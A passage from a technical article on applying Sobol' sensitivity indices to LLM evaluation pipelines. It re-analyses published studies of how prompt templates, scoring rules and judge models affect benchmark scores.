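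The matching first-order formula is less reliable for small indices because it subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers. In the example, a 3% error in the 29 would almost double the template's index or reduce it nearly to zero. For small indices, *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* recommends a different formula based on products of scores, and the *sensobol* package uses that formula by default.

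### Small grids need no sampling

The same design works for discrete factors if the evaluator divides the range from 0 to 1 into one section per option, each as long as the option's weight, and uses a random number to select a section. But the swapped column often contains the same option as the original, which makes the hybrid configuration identical to the one in A. With two equally likely options, this happens in half of the rows.

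Suppose a pipeline has 5 templates, 3 judges, 2 scoring rules, 2 numbers of examples in the prompt and 3 temperatures, which makes a full grid of 180 configurations. With N = 512, the design requires 512 × 7 = 3,584 runs, or about 20 per configuration on average. About 956 of the 2,560 hybrid rows repeat a row of A. Reusing stored scores would avoid the repeated runs, but the design would still only estimate indices that can be computed exactly from the full grid, apart from noise in the scores.

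The grid becomes cheaper still if the evaluator stores the model's answers. Judges and scoring rules act only after the model has answered, so the model has to run once for each combination of template, number of examples and temperature:

| | Benchmark runs | Answers for 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling with N = 512 | 3,584 | 1,792,000 |
| Full grid, new answers each time | 180 | 90,000 |
| Full grid, stored answers | 30 | 15,000 |

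Each of the three judges then grades the 15,000 answers, which takes 45,000 judge calls. Applying both scoring rules to the stored verdicts takes almost no compute. But each harness needs its own set of answers, because the harness affects how they are generated.

Grids lose this advantage as the number of factors grows. Each additional factor multiplies the size of the grid but adds only N runs to the sampling design. With ten factors, sampling at N = 512 takes 6,144 runs, while a full grid takes 1,024 runs if each factor has two options and 59,049 if each has three.

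### Combining a grid with sampled parameters

A grid cannot cover every value of a continuous pass threshold, but the evaluator can still run every combination of the structural choices around it, using the same sample of parameter values in each. Comparing a structural choice's options at identical parameter values then gives its total effect. If there are several parameters, the evaluator also swaps columns within each structural combination and averages the results using the combinations' weights.

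With a single parameter, no swapping is necessary. Its total effect is the average of the variances it causes within each structural combination, as in the earlier example of exact match and the graded rule. Exact match has no threshold, so it needs to run only once in that example.

The number of model calls needed to test a new parameter value depends on where the parameter enters the pipeline. An evaluator can try 1,000 thresholds on a judge's existing ratings without another model call, but each new temperature requires a new set of answers. If the score changes smoothly with temperature, a few evenly spaced values will usually give more accurate averages than the same number of random ones.

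### Estimating variances from a pilot

Messing estimates the variances from a pilot study by fitting a mixed model, a regression with fixed effects for some factors and random effects for others. The fitting method, restricted maximum likelihood, finds the variances that make the observed scores most probable while allowing for the fixed effects it estimates. Unlike simple sums of squares, this method also works when some scores are missing.

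The pilot shows where more runs would help. In a study of a safety benchmark, Messing projected the cost and precision of 360 designs. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cost 9 times as much and reduced the standard error by 49%. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions, cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only another 5%.

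Repeated calls to the same judge were also a poor use of the budget in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of language models that grade essays. For nine of twelve judges, one call per essay was enough for a dependability of at least 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other three needed two calls. Repetition also does not correct a judge that is too strict or too lenient. Evaluators still need some repetition to measure the highest-order interaction, because with one score per combination they cannot separate that interaction from noise.

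A pilot with many items can still be too small in other ways. If an evaluator treats the judges as a sample of all possible judges, the precision of their variance depends mainly on how many judges there are. For normally distributed effects, even with each judge's average known exactly, the 95% interval for the true variance is:

| Number of options sampled | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
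| 2 | 0.2 × estimate | 1,018 × estimate |
| 3 | 0.27 × estimate | 39 × estimate |
| 5 | 0.36 × estimate | 8.3 × estimate |
| 10 | 0.47 × estimate | 3.3 × estimate |

A pilot with two or three judges can therefore support claims about those judges only.

### When the grid is too large to run

In *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses*, Liu, Althoff and Heer (2023) looked for ways to run only part of a grid. One method cycles through every option of every decision, each time picking a random untested combination that includes that option. At best, this was twice as fast as choosing combinations purely at random. On average, about 20% of a grid was enough to estimate the sensitivity to each decision accurately. Their preferred measure compares the distributions of results under each option and is not a Sobol' index, so the 20% may not apply to total effects.

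Evaluators may also want to use runs they already have. *Sensitivity analysis from a single input/output sample* (2023) points out that the swapped-column design does not allow this because it needs specially arranged configurations. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) describes methods that sort existing runs into bins and compare the bins' averages. For a discrete factor, each option can be its own bin. The averages give first-order indices if the factors varied independently in the existing runs, but they do not give total effects.

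A more ambitious solution is to fit a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the available runs and calculate the indices from its predictions for the whole grid. Frank Hutter and colleagues introduced a popular version in 2014, and *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) uses it to study the settings of machine-learning algorithms. The 2014 method fits a random forest, a collection of decision trees each trained on a random sample of the runs. Each tree predicts a score for every combination of settings, including those not yet run. The method divides the variance of each tree's predictions among the settings and their interactions, then averages over the trees. The results are Sobol' indices of the forest, and they match the pipeline's only if the forest predicts the pipeline's scores well.

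Rewolinski and colleagues, who developed the DECIDE framework, show how this can fail. They built a grid from three decisions with two options each. Changing either of the first two always moves the accuracy by 5 points, but the direction depends on the other, so they act only through their interaction. Changing the third always moves the accuracy by 4 points in the same direction. We can convert their exact values into Sobol' indices and compare them with the forest's:

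| | Exact: S_i, S_Ti | Random forest: S_i, S_Ti |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | 0, 0.61 | 0.11, 0.36 |
| Second decision | 0, 0.61 | 0.12, 0.35 |
| Third decision | 0.39, 0.39 | 0.48, 0.63 |

The forest wrongly gives the third decision the largest total effect. Each tree sees only about two thirds of the eight configurations, and its predictions for the rest tend towards the overall average, which weakens the estimated interaction. Two other random-forest importance measures and a linear regression without interaction terms also ranked the third decision first. The regression gave the first two decisions no importance. This ranking is correct for first-order indices, and is wrong only when an analyst uses it to decide which factors are safe to ignore.

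Eight configurations are an especially hard test for a random forest, and a grid that small doesn't need a surrogate. On the 1,728 analyses of hurricane names, the forest's ranking of total effects agreed almost perfectly with the exact one. A linear regression did much worse, with an adjusted R² of only 0.49. Rewolinski and colleagues also show that a forest that reproduces every score exactly gives the same importances as direct calculation, so a surrogate adds nothing once the full grid is available.

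Defenders of surrogates have in mind cases where neither a full grid nor a swapped-column design is available. *Learning to Design RNA* (2018), for example, used Hutter's method on a system with many settings and relatively few runs, most of them near good settings because they came from a search for the best performance. Rewolinski and colleagues acknowledge that their own method may be infeasible when each configuration is expensive to run, and suggest estimating its results from a carefully chosen subset of configurations.

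A surrogate is therefore reasonable if the evaluator tests it on held-out configurations and reports the error. If it explains only 60% of the variance in those scores, the remaining 40% may come from interactions. When new runs are possible, the swapped-column design is worth considering first. In the comparison by Puy and colleagues, the Jansen estimator ranked inputs almost perfectly at roughly 50 runs per factor, which would mean about 500 runs for ten factors.

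### Noise and the uncertainty of an index

Random variation between runs inflates total-effect estimates. Suppose again that each score in the eight-score grid has a noise variance of 10. In the swapped-column design, the two scores in a pair have separate noise, which adds 10 units to the average for every factor. The scoring rule's expected total effect rises from 4 units to 14 and the total variance from 30 to 40, so its index rises from 0.13 to about 0.35. A factor with no effect would have an index of about 0.25. The scoring rule's first-order estimate falls from 0.13 to 0.10, because the noise cancels in the numerator but not the denominator.

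On a full grid with one run per configuration, the noise adds only half its variance to the total effect of a two-option factor, as calculated earlier. With m equally weighted options the fraction is 1 − 1/m, or 80% for five options, so noise alone can make the template look more important than the scoring rule. Because all judges grade the same stored answers, however, random variation in the answers that raises or lowers every judge's score equally does not affect the judge's index.

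To correct for this, evaluators can run each configuration at least twice, estimate the noise variance from the differences, and subtract its expected contribution from the numerator and denominator. In the swapped-column example, (14 − 10)/(40 − 10) gives the correct value of 0.13. For the pipeline with 180 configurations, a second set of answers raises the number of generation runs from 30 to 60.

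An evaluator should also report an interval for each index, and the right method depends on what could have turned out differently:

- For a swapped-column design, resample the N rows with replacement, always keeping the scores in a row together, and recalculate the indices many times.
- For a full grid, resample the repeated runs. To make a claim about similar items in general, resample the items as well, using the same selection for every configuration.
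- For a claim about options that nobody tested, use the variance between the sampled options, with intervals as wide as those in the table above.

Resampling does not remove the inflation from noise, because the new estimates centre on the inflated value. Evaluators should therefore subtract the noise first. As a further check, the *sensobol* package can estimate the index of a dummy factor that has no influence. In its demonstration, the third input had a total-effect estimate of 0.035, too small to distinguish from the error in the dummy's index.

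Two factors may differ in importance even when the intervals for their indices overlap. Estimates from the same runs share some errors, so the difference between two indices can be estimated more precisely than either index. *Statistical inference for Sobol pick freeze Monte Carlo method* (2013) derives the joint distribution of the estimates for large samples and uses it to test such differences. With resampling, the evaluator can instead count how often one factor's index exceeds the other's.

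## Measured effects of prompt templates and scoring rules

In 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported that changing only formatting details, such as capital letters, spaces and separators, could change a language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Messing cites this figure to show how much room a developer has to pick a favourable prompt. The figure is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy, so it can't be converted into a Sobol' index. The standard deviation across all the formats could be as high as 38 points, or quite small if one format scored badly and the many others scored about the same.

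GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, two of the strongest models of early 2025, varied less. In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran each model eight times on three benchmarks, with different solved examples in the prompt each time. The best and worst runs were 7 to 12 points apart, and the standard deviations were 2 to 4 points, including any noise between runs. Li and colleagues call all six gaps statistically significant, but only two, both of 12 points, have p-values low enough to remain significant after correcting for the choice of the most extreme of 28 possible pairs of runs. To reduce the variation, they draw new examples, option labels and task descriptions for every item instead of once per run. The effects of particular settings then partly cancel, and they needed less than half the usual compute to reach the same stability.

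### Half of the variance or 2.7%

Two studies seem to contradict each other on how much prompts contribute to the variance in scores. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) attributes about half of the variance in most open-weight models' performance to changes in the prompt that keep its meaning. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, the share is more than half. Messing (2026) also studied MMLU and attributes 2.7% of the variance to prompts.

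Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six Llama and Qwen models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They altered each question in 15 ways. Some alterations damage the text, for example with typos, missing small words or split words. Others put five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt, or add a persona or an emotional phrase. The last three are paraphrases written by GPT-4o. A judge checked 2,400 of the damaged questions and found five that had lost information needed for the answer.

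Their output Y is 1 if a single answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For each model and benchmark, the prompt's share is

E[V(Y | item)] / V(Y)

The total-effect index of the wording includes the interaction between wording and item, as well as noise between runs, because each model answered each version only once. Romanou and colleagues therefore describe it as an upper bound. The index is somewhat above 25% for the two commercial models.

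| | Romanou and colleagues | Messing |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight, analysed separately | Three, analysed together |
| Prompt changes | 15, including typos and padding | Four equivalent wordings |
| Output | One answer from one run | Average over 200 items, with all wordings, three temperatures and eight repetitions |
| Variance in the denominator | Items and wording | Also differences between models |
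| Prompt share on MMLU | Over 50% | 2.7% |

Messing's 2.7% is also a total-effect index, but it measures the effect of a set of four wordings on the average score. Items account for about 80% of the variance in that average. Every prompt term is divided by the number of wordings, so with a single wording the share would be about 10%. The denominator matters less, since leaving out the two terms for differences between models would raise the 2.7% only to 3.3%. When Messing fitted the model on a log-odds scale, the share was 6.1%.

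The change of output explains little of the rest of the gap. Romanou and colleagues do not report first-order indices, but their accuracy tables allow a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.5's average score over the six benchmarks ranged from 72.2% to 80.1% depending on the prompt's wording, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A single answer that is correct 77% of the time has a standard deviation of 42 points. Squaring the ratio of these two standard deviations gives a first-order index of about 0.002. The index is about 0.02 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most sensitive model. Almost all of the reported prompt share therefore comes from effects that differ from item to item, or from noise.

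If we put these numbers for Claude Opus 4.5 into Messing's formula, with 200 items and four wordings, the prompt share falls from 25% to between 14% and 20%, depending on how much of the 25% is noise. Averaging over items shrinks the item-specific effects of wording, but it shrinks the variance between items just as much.

Most of the gap must then come from the prompt changes themselves and from the models. Under the default settings, the typo generator has a 50% chance of altering each word, which damages the prompt far more than a change of template does. Messing's four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. The two studies' results agree where they tested nearly the same thing. The three paraphrases changed Claude's accuracy by less than half a point. Four of the open-weight models lost at most 1.2 points, and the other two gained up to 3. GPT-5 is the exception, with losses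 of about 5 points. But it lost at least 3.5 points under every change except padding, even when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation, and one run is not enough to determine why.

Among the six open-weight models, a single change to the prompt still altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

### The template that did not ask for a letter

The prompt mentioned earlier that would have raised Messing's share to 70% was a fifth wording without the instruction to answer with a letter. Many responses to it were cut off, and the 70% comes from counting those responses as wrong. A rough calculation from Messing's other figures suggests that this wording would produce a 70% share if its accuracy were about 15 to 20 points below that of the other four.

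The models presumably knew as much as before. The large share depends on a template without the instruction, a length limit that cuts responses off, and a scoring rule that counts them as wrong. It would appear as an effect of the template only because the length limit and the scoring rule stayed the same. An evaluator who varied all three would attribute much of the 70% to their interactions.

Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that Claude 3 responded to the standard prompt with complete sentences, although the solved examples were meant to elicit a single letter. The evaluators added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter" for this model. This repaired the score, but it also made the prompt different from the one used for other models, so comparisons with them include any effect of the added instruction.

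Some of the brittleness that Romanou and colleagues measured probably has the same cause. Their scoring rule accepts an answer only if the model puts it between a prescribed pair of markers. When they added solved examples and put the prompt in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%. A confused model that guessed on four-option questions would still be right about a quarter of the time, so many of Llama's answers must have been missing or in the wrong format.

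### Does a judge make the effect disappear?

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring rules. If they are right, this sensitivity is largely an interaction between template and scoring rule. They tested seven models with 12 templates on each of six benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA, GPQA-Diamond, NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA. They scored the answers with conventional rules and also had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge each one against the reference answer.

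On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the conventional rule, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible for 12 values with so small a standard deviation.) The order of the models became more stable as well. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means that both templates produce the same order:

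| Benchmark | Conventional rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

SimpleQA has no conventional rule, and its correlation under the judge was 0.81.

Hua and colleagues do not calculate Sobol' indices, but for two older models they print the mean and standard deviation under both rules. With equal weights on the two rules, this is enough for some of the indices and for limits on the others:

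| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation, conventional rule | 37.1%, 14.1 points | 61.3%, 3.9 points |
| Mean and standard deviation, judge | 55.9%, 1.8 points | 62.9%, 1.0 point |
| Scoring rule: S_i | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Scoring rule: S_Ti | 0.67 to 0.80 | 0.32 to 0.76 |
| Template: S_i | 0.20 to 0.33 | 0.24 to 0.68 |
| Template: S_Ti | 0.53 | 0.92 |

The limits are wide because the paper does not report whether the templates that did well under one rule also did well under the other. For Llama-2, the interaction between template and rule accounts for between 20% and 33% of the variance. The template's first-order index is not zero, even though the template hardly matters under the judge. The variance due to the template splits equally between its first-order effect and the interaction, as it did for the pass threshold that affected only the graded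 rule.

The claim about rigid matching needs qualifying, because the conventional rule doesn't match text on the three multiple-choice benchmarks. It counts the option that the model assigns the highest probability as the answer. The judge reads a response that the model wrote, so replacing the rule with the judge changes which behaviour the evaluator measures as well as how strictly. Four of the 12 templates number the options instead of lettering them, and Gemma-2's worst score of 25% is what guessing would produce, so under some templates the probabilities may have carried no information about the answer.

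NarrativeQA and MATH are better tests of rigid matching, because the conventional rule and the judge both score written answers. The judge helped on NarrativeQA, where the conventional rule counts overlapping words and so gives "fifty years" only half credit when the reference is "50 years". On MATH, the conventional rule accepts equivalent expressions, and it was as stable as the judge. The remedy is therefore a rule that accepts correct answers in different forms, and a judge is one such rule.

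### Stable averages and unstable answers

Hua and colleagues also asked three people to grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. All 12 templates led to the same result for only 73% of the questions, and for 52% on GPQA-Diamond. Hua and colleagues nevertheless conclude that templates have minimal impact on whether an answer is correct.

They summarise this agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if the templates always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce. For right-or-wrong answers under 12 templates, kappa converts exactly into the total-effect index of the template for a single answer:

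S_T = (1 − κ) × 11/12

The result ranges from 0.19 on SimpleQA to 0.30 on GPQA-Diamond. Each value comes from one model and only 50 questions, but the values are close to the somewhat above 25% that Romanou and colleagues report for commercial models. Because humans graded the answers, this part of the sensitivity is real and not an artifact of rigid matching.

For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the prompt template's total-effect index for a single answer is 0.22. Its first-order index is about 0.0002 under the judge, compared with at least 0.31 under the conventional rule. Under the judge, changing the template therefore changes which questions Gemma-2 gets right but hardly affects how many. A benchmark average can be robust even when rephrasing a single question changes the answer a user gets.

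*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark for measuring how sensitive judges are to their own prompts. Yagubyan gave two judges two equivalent sets of instructions for choosing the better of two answers. One judge's usual verdict was the same under both sets for 8 of 10 questions, and the other's was the same for 7 of 10. Ten questions are very few, and choosing between two good answers is harder than comparing an answer with a reference. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues got nearly the same mean accuracies when GPT-4o-mini replaced Gemini as the judge, but they did not vary the judge's instructions.

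### Twelve models under different scoring rules

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, held the answers fixed and changed only the rule. The benchmark has 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, and 12 models answered them with one prompt per task type. Pall scored the answers in three ways:

- The strict rule accepts an exact match, a close enough match of words, or the same set of numbers.
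- The judge rule uses the verdict of phi4-mini, a small model from Microsoft.
- The combined rule accepts an answer if either of the other two does.

For 62 yes-or-no questions about contradictions between documents, all three rules simply compare the yes or no.

Accuracy ranged from 75.1% to 89.7% under the strict rule, from 87.2% to 94.8% under the judge, and from 94.1% to 98.0% under the combined rule. The rank correlation between strict and judge scores was −0.27, which is not significantly different from zero with 12 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from tenth place under the strict rule to first under the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.7% under both but fell from first place to ninth because other models' scores rose. DeepSeek-R1-Distill came last under the strict rule, seventh under the judge, and joint first under the combined rule.

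Pall publishes the full grid of scores, so we can calculate the indices. With the model as a second factor and equal weights on the strict rule and the judge, they are:

| | S_i | S_Ti |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Model | 0.09 | 0.26 |

The scoring rule's first-order index is large because the judge's scores are 12 points higher on average. That difference does not affect the models' ranking, but the interaction between model and rule does, and it accounts for more of the variance (16%) than the stable differences between models (9%). Sampling error contributes to the interaction. With 406 questions, an accuracy of 92% has a standard error of 1.3 points, while the models' scores under the judge have a standard deviation of only 2.3 points.

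Errors by the judge also contribute. Pall graded 174 answers on which phi4-mini and a second judge disagreed, and sided with phi4-mini on 43% of them. Depending on the model, the judge also rejected 3% to 14% of the answers that the strict rule had accepted. Pall's test did not support the explanation that the rest arises because the strict rule penalises long answers. After adjustment for task and model, response length did not predict whether the judge would overturn a strict failure.

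Pall also varied the rounding tolerance in the judge's instructions, which allowed rounding within 1%, within 0.1% or not at all. Seven of the 12 models moved by at least four ranks. Eleven of the 12 scored lower with the 1% tolerance than with none, and LLaMA-3.3-70B fell from 94.3% to 88.7%. A wider tolerance can only make more answers acceptable, so the judge cannot have been applying it as written. It must have been reacting to the changed wording or varying for some other reason, although Pall interprets the rank changes as sensitivity to the tolerance.

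### Which parts of a prompt matter

Most studies treat a template as a single factor. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, divided it into three parts with three options each:

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Criteria | None, short grade descriptions, full rubric |
| Calibration | None, the usual distribution of grades, the distribution plus a warning against bunching marks in the middle |
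| Strategy | Mark directly, assess three qualities first, choose a grade band first |

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked 153 psychology essays from three British universities under all 27 combinations. Here the language model is the judge, and the output is its root mean square error, which measures how far its marks typically are from the human marks.

Corsi and colleagues report η² for each part. The grid is complete and balanced, so these values are first-order Sobol' indices for the error. For Gemini, the criteria had an index of 0.57. For GPT, the strategy had an index of 0.35. For Claude, the strategy had an index of 0.32 and the calibration 0.24. The paper does not give values for the other parts, which were not significant. The estimates are imprecise, and even the largest has a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.78. Noise also inflates them, so a part with no effect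 would get an index of about 0.08 on average.

They do not report total-effect indices. For Claude's strategy, the total-effect index must lie between 0.32 and 0.76, because the calibration alone accounts for 0.24. Tests found no significant pairwise interactions, but with 27 errors per model they had little power to detect any.

Corsi and colleagues conclude that a finding about one model does not carry over to another. The criteria do seem to matter much more for Gemini, but the strategy had almost the same index for GPT and Claude. They analysed each model separately and did not test whether the indices differ between models. An analysis of all 81 conditions with the model as a fourth factor would directly measure how the model interacts with the other three factors.

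At one university, the error ranged from 5.8 marks in the best condition to 10.9 in the worst, which was less accurate than giving every essay the average mark (an error of 7.0). The best and worst conditions used different models at all three universities, so these gaps combine the effects of model and prompt.

### Templates and scoring rules on the same answers

These studies point to one pattern. Equivalent wordings move a benchmark average by a point or two in most cases, even though they change many individual answers. The largest effects occur when a template elicits a form of answer that the scoring rule does not recognise. That is a conclusion from separate studies, each of which left out part of the grid:

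| Study | Templates | Scoring rules | Same answers under every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, on MMLU | 4 | 1 | – |
| Romanou and colleagues | 16, including the original | 1 | – |
| Hua and colleagues | 12 | 2 | Not on multiple-choice questions |
| Pall | 1 per task type | 3 | Yes |
| Corsi and colleagues | 27 | 1 | – |

None of these studies crosses templates with three scoring rules (a strict text pattern, a lenient one and a judge) on the same multiple-choice answers. None varies the length limit together with the template and the scoring rule, although Messing's fifth wording suggests that this combination could matter most. None varies the judge's instructions together with the template.

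Rescoring stored answers would fill the first of these gaps with little extra computation, since Messing, Romanou and colleagues, and Hua and colleagues have all generated answers under several templates. Varying the length limit would require generating new answers.

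## Measured effects of judge models and agent harnesses

AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, tests whether a model's answers cross safety lines in 12 categories of hazard, such as self-harm and violent crime. Messing took four models' answers to 36 of its prompts, 141 answers after three exclusions, and had three judges rate each one as safe or unsafe. He also varied the wording of the judges' instructions and repeated the calls. The variance of the average rating divides as follows:

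| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 43.8% |
| Item alone | 20.8% |
| Item-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Wording-judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | below 0.5% |
| Everything else | about 6% |

The judge's first-order index is 0.44, and adding its interactions with items and wordings gives a total-effect index of 0.73. The wording's first-order index is below 0.005, but a change of wording makes some judges stricter and others more lenient. This interaction raises the wording's total-effect index to at least 0.12, and to 0.19 if all the small terms involve the wording.

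The 12.4% also depends on how much averaging the study did. It used three judges and five wordings, so Messing's formula divides the judge term by 3 and the wording-judge term by 15. With one judge and one wording, the judge term grows from 43.8 to 131 in the same units, and the wording-judge term from 12.4 to 186. The interaction is then the largest source of variance, at close to half of the total. This calculation assumes that the published shares describe the full design, which seems right because the assumption reproduces the 49% reduction in standard error that Messing projects for three judges and three wordings.

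About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and the judges disagreed mainly over borderline cases, such as whether a refusal was adequate. Messing suggests recalibrating or removing a judge whose average is far from the others', and rereading individual answers when the item-judge interaction is large. His variance shares do not describe AILuminate's official scores. Version 1.0 of the benchmark combined several judges, and since version 1.2 it has used a deterministic evaluator that MLCommons trained.

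### Prompting strategies that suit only some judges

In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) crossed four open-weight judges with nine prompting strategies, such as giving the judge an expert role or writing its instructions in the language of the text. The judges gave 1.07 million scores from 1 to 5 to texts in 27 languages. The judge explains 8.7% of the total variance in scores (η² = 0.087), the strategy 1.2% and their interaction 5.6%. These are 56%, 8% and 36% of the explained variance. The other 84.5% of the total variance is unexplained, and much of it must come from differences between the texts.

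| Task | Judge alone | Strategy alone | Interaction | Judge: S_Ti at least | Strategy: S_Ti at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.087 | 0.012 | 0.056 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Summarisation | 0.438 | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Question answering | 0.251 | 0.059 | 0.247 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Mathematics | 0.222 | 0.036 | 0.297 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Translation | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
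| Translation without SSA-MTE | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.114 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The totals are lower bounds because the analysis has only two factors. If a judge is harsher on Yoruba than on French, that interaction belongs in the judge's total effect, but a two-factor analysis leaves it in the residual. In one such interaction, translating the instructions into the language of the text lowered the scores of the judge Aya Expanse by 2.16 points for Yoruba and raised them by 0.20 for French.

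The top row is also less exact than the others because it pools the scores from all tasks. Not every strategy applies to every task, so strategy and task are not independent in the pooled scores. Within each task, the grid is nearly complete, so the η² values are close to first-order Sobol' indices.

Much of the difference between the rows comes from how varied the texts are. SSA-MTE, which supplies about a third of all scores in the study, contains machine translations that differ so much in quality that the judge's share of the variance is tiny. The other datasets contain human-written reference answers, most of which deserve high marks, so the scores vary little and the choice of judge accounts for more of the variance. When Mehrabi and colleagues gave three of the judges real system outputs, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.6–0.7 points to 1.0–1.4. The judge's share would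 probably be smaller for such outputs than for reference answers.

Gemma 3's unusually low scores for question-answering texts with the plainest prompt inflate the interaction. They averaged only 2.29, but with the other strategies Gemma's scores were similar to those of the other judges. Mehrabi and colleagues report that instructions in the language of the text raised Gemma's scores by 0.83 points and lowered Aya's by 0.32. They measured both changes from the plainest prompt, so part of Gemma's rise may come from its low starting point.

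### One judge's effect on a model's average

A judge's share of the variance grows when an evaluator averages over many items. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured this share for both single scores and averages. Five models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) each answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, ten times and completed the 50 simulated mental health support sessions of MindEval five times. The same models then judged all the answers, including their own.

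The first two rows below come from Zhu and colleagues' analysis of each model's scores separately. The last two use their table of 25 averages, one for each pair of model and judge, with the model as a second factor.

| | MT-Bench | MindEval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's share for a single score | 18–29% | 32–73% |
| Judge's share for one model's average | 95–97% | 96–99% |
| Judge: S_i, S_Ti across all five models | 0.35, 0.57 | 0.20, 0.37 |
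| Model: S_i, S_Ti across all five models | 0.43, 0.65 | 0.63, 0.80 |

The shares above 94% apply when an evaluator picks one judge at random to score one given model. Across all five models, differences between models account for more of the variance than differences between judges. The interaction between model and judge, which can change the models' ranking, accounts for 22% of the variance on MT-Bench and 17% on MindEval. On MT-Bench, the panel's averages for the top three models are within 0.14 points of each other, and three different models come first depending on the judge.

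Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges. The evaluator shuffles the questions and assigns the answers to five judges in turn, so that each judge grades an equal share and differences in average leniency cancel out. This requires no more grading than using one judge. For Qwen's answers on MT-Bench, their variance estimates imply a standard error of 0.99 points if one randomly chosen judge grades all 80 answers, and 0.20 with rotation.

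The table below compares four ways of allocating five judge calls per question. In the formulas, n is the number of questions, B is the number of calls per question, σ²_β is the variance between answers to the same question, σ²_γ is the variance between judges, and σ²_ε is the residual variance. The last column gives the share of simulated MT-Bench evaluations in which the winner differed from the full panel's.

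| Method | Variance apart from differences between questions | Different winner |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | σ²_γ + (σ²_β + σ²_ε)/(nB) | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | (σ²_β + σ²_γ + σ²_ε)/(nB) | 33% |
| All five judges for each answer | (5σ²_β + σ²_ε)/(nB) | 27% |
| Rotation | (σ²_β + σ²_ε)/(nB) | 20% |

Having all five judges grade each answer takes five calls per answer, so the evaluation covers fewer answers. Extra calls to a single judge do not help either. At 50 calls per question, a single judge still picked a different winner about half the time, compared with 0.2% for rotation. On MindEval, a single judge picked a different winner in about 20% of evaluations, but the other three methods never did.

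Rotation cancels only a judge's average leniency. If a judge is harsh on only some questions, the effect stays in σ²_ε and shrinks with more data instead of cancelling. Measuring each judge's leniency once and subtracting it would be unreliable, because leniency can change between benchmarks. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but gave scores below the panel average on MindEval.

### Seven models scoring the same texts

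Judges might disagree less if they had a precise definition to apply. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) tested this outside AI benchmarking in *Same Text, Different Numbers*. Seven models from different companies scored 1,946 earnings call transcripts on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. All received the same prompts and ran at a temperature of 0.

On average over the measures, differences between the texts accounted for 34.4% of the variance, systematic differences between the models for 33.4% and the residual for 32.2%. For models in general, the choice of model therefore has a first-order index of 0.33. Its total-effect index is at most 0.66, because the residual contains both the interaction between model and text and any noise between runs. For the seven models on the list, the first-order index is about 0.30 and the total-effect index is at most about 0.59.

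The texts' share was 74% for sentiment, 13% for integrity and only 4% for the specificity ratio, which was supposed to be the most objective measure. Each model was prompted to count names, dates, amounts and other specific items, then divide by the number of words. But the median count ranged from 12 items for one model to 100 for another, and the models' word totals ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. Using the true word counts raised the average rank correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47. Evaluators should therefore use ordinary code for counting where possible, although half of the problem here was deciding which items to count.

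Models can also cite the same evidence and score it differently. When Best Buy's managers discussed import tariffs on a call, OpenAI's model gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75 and Alibaba's Qwen gave it 0, although both explanations mentioned the tariffs. The models' stated confidence did not help identify reliable scores, since agreement was slightly lower when both models in a pair reported high confidence.

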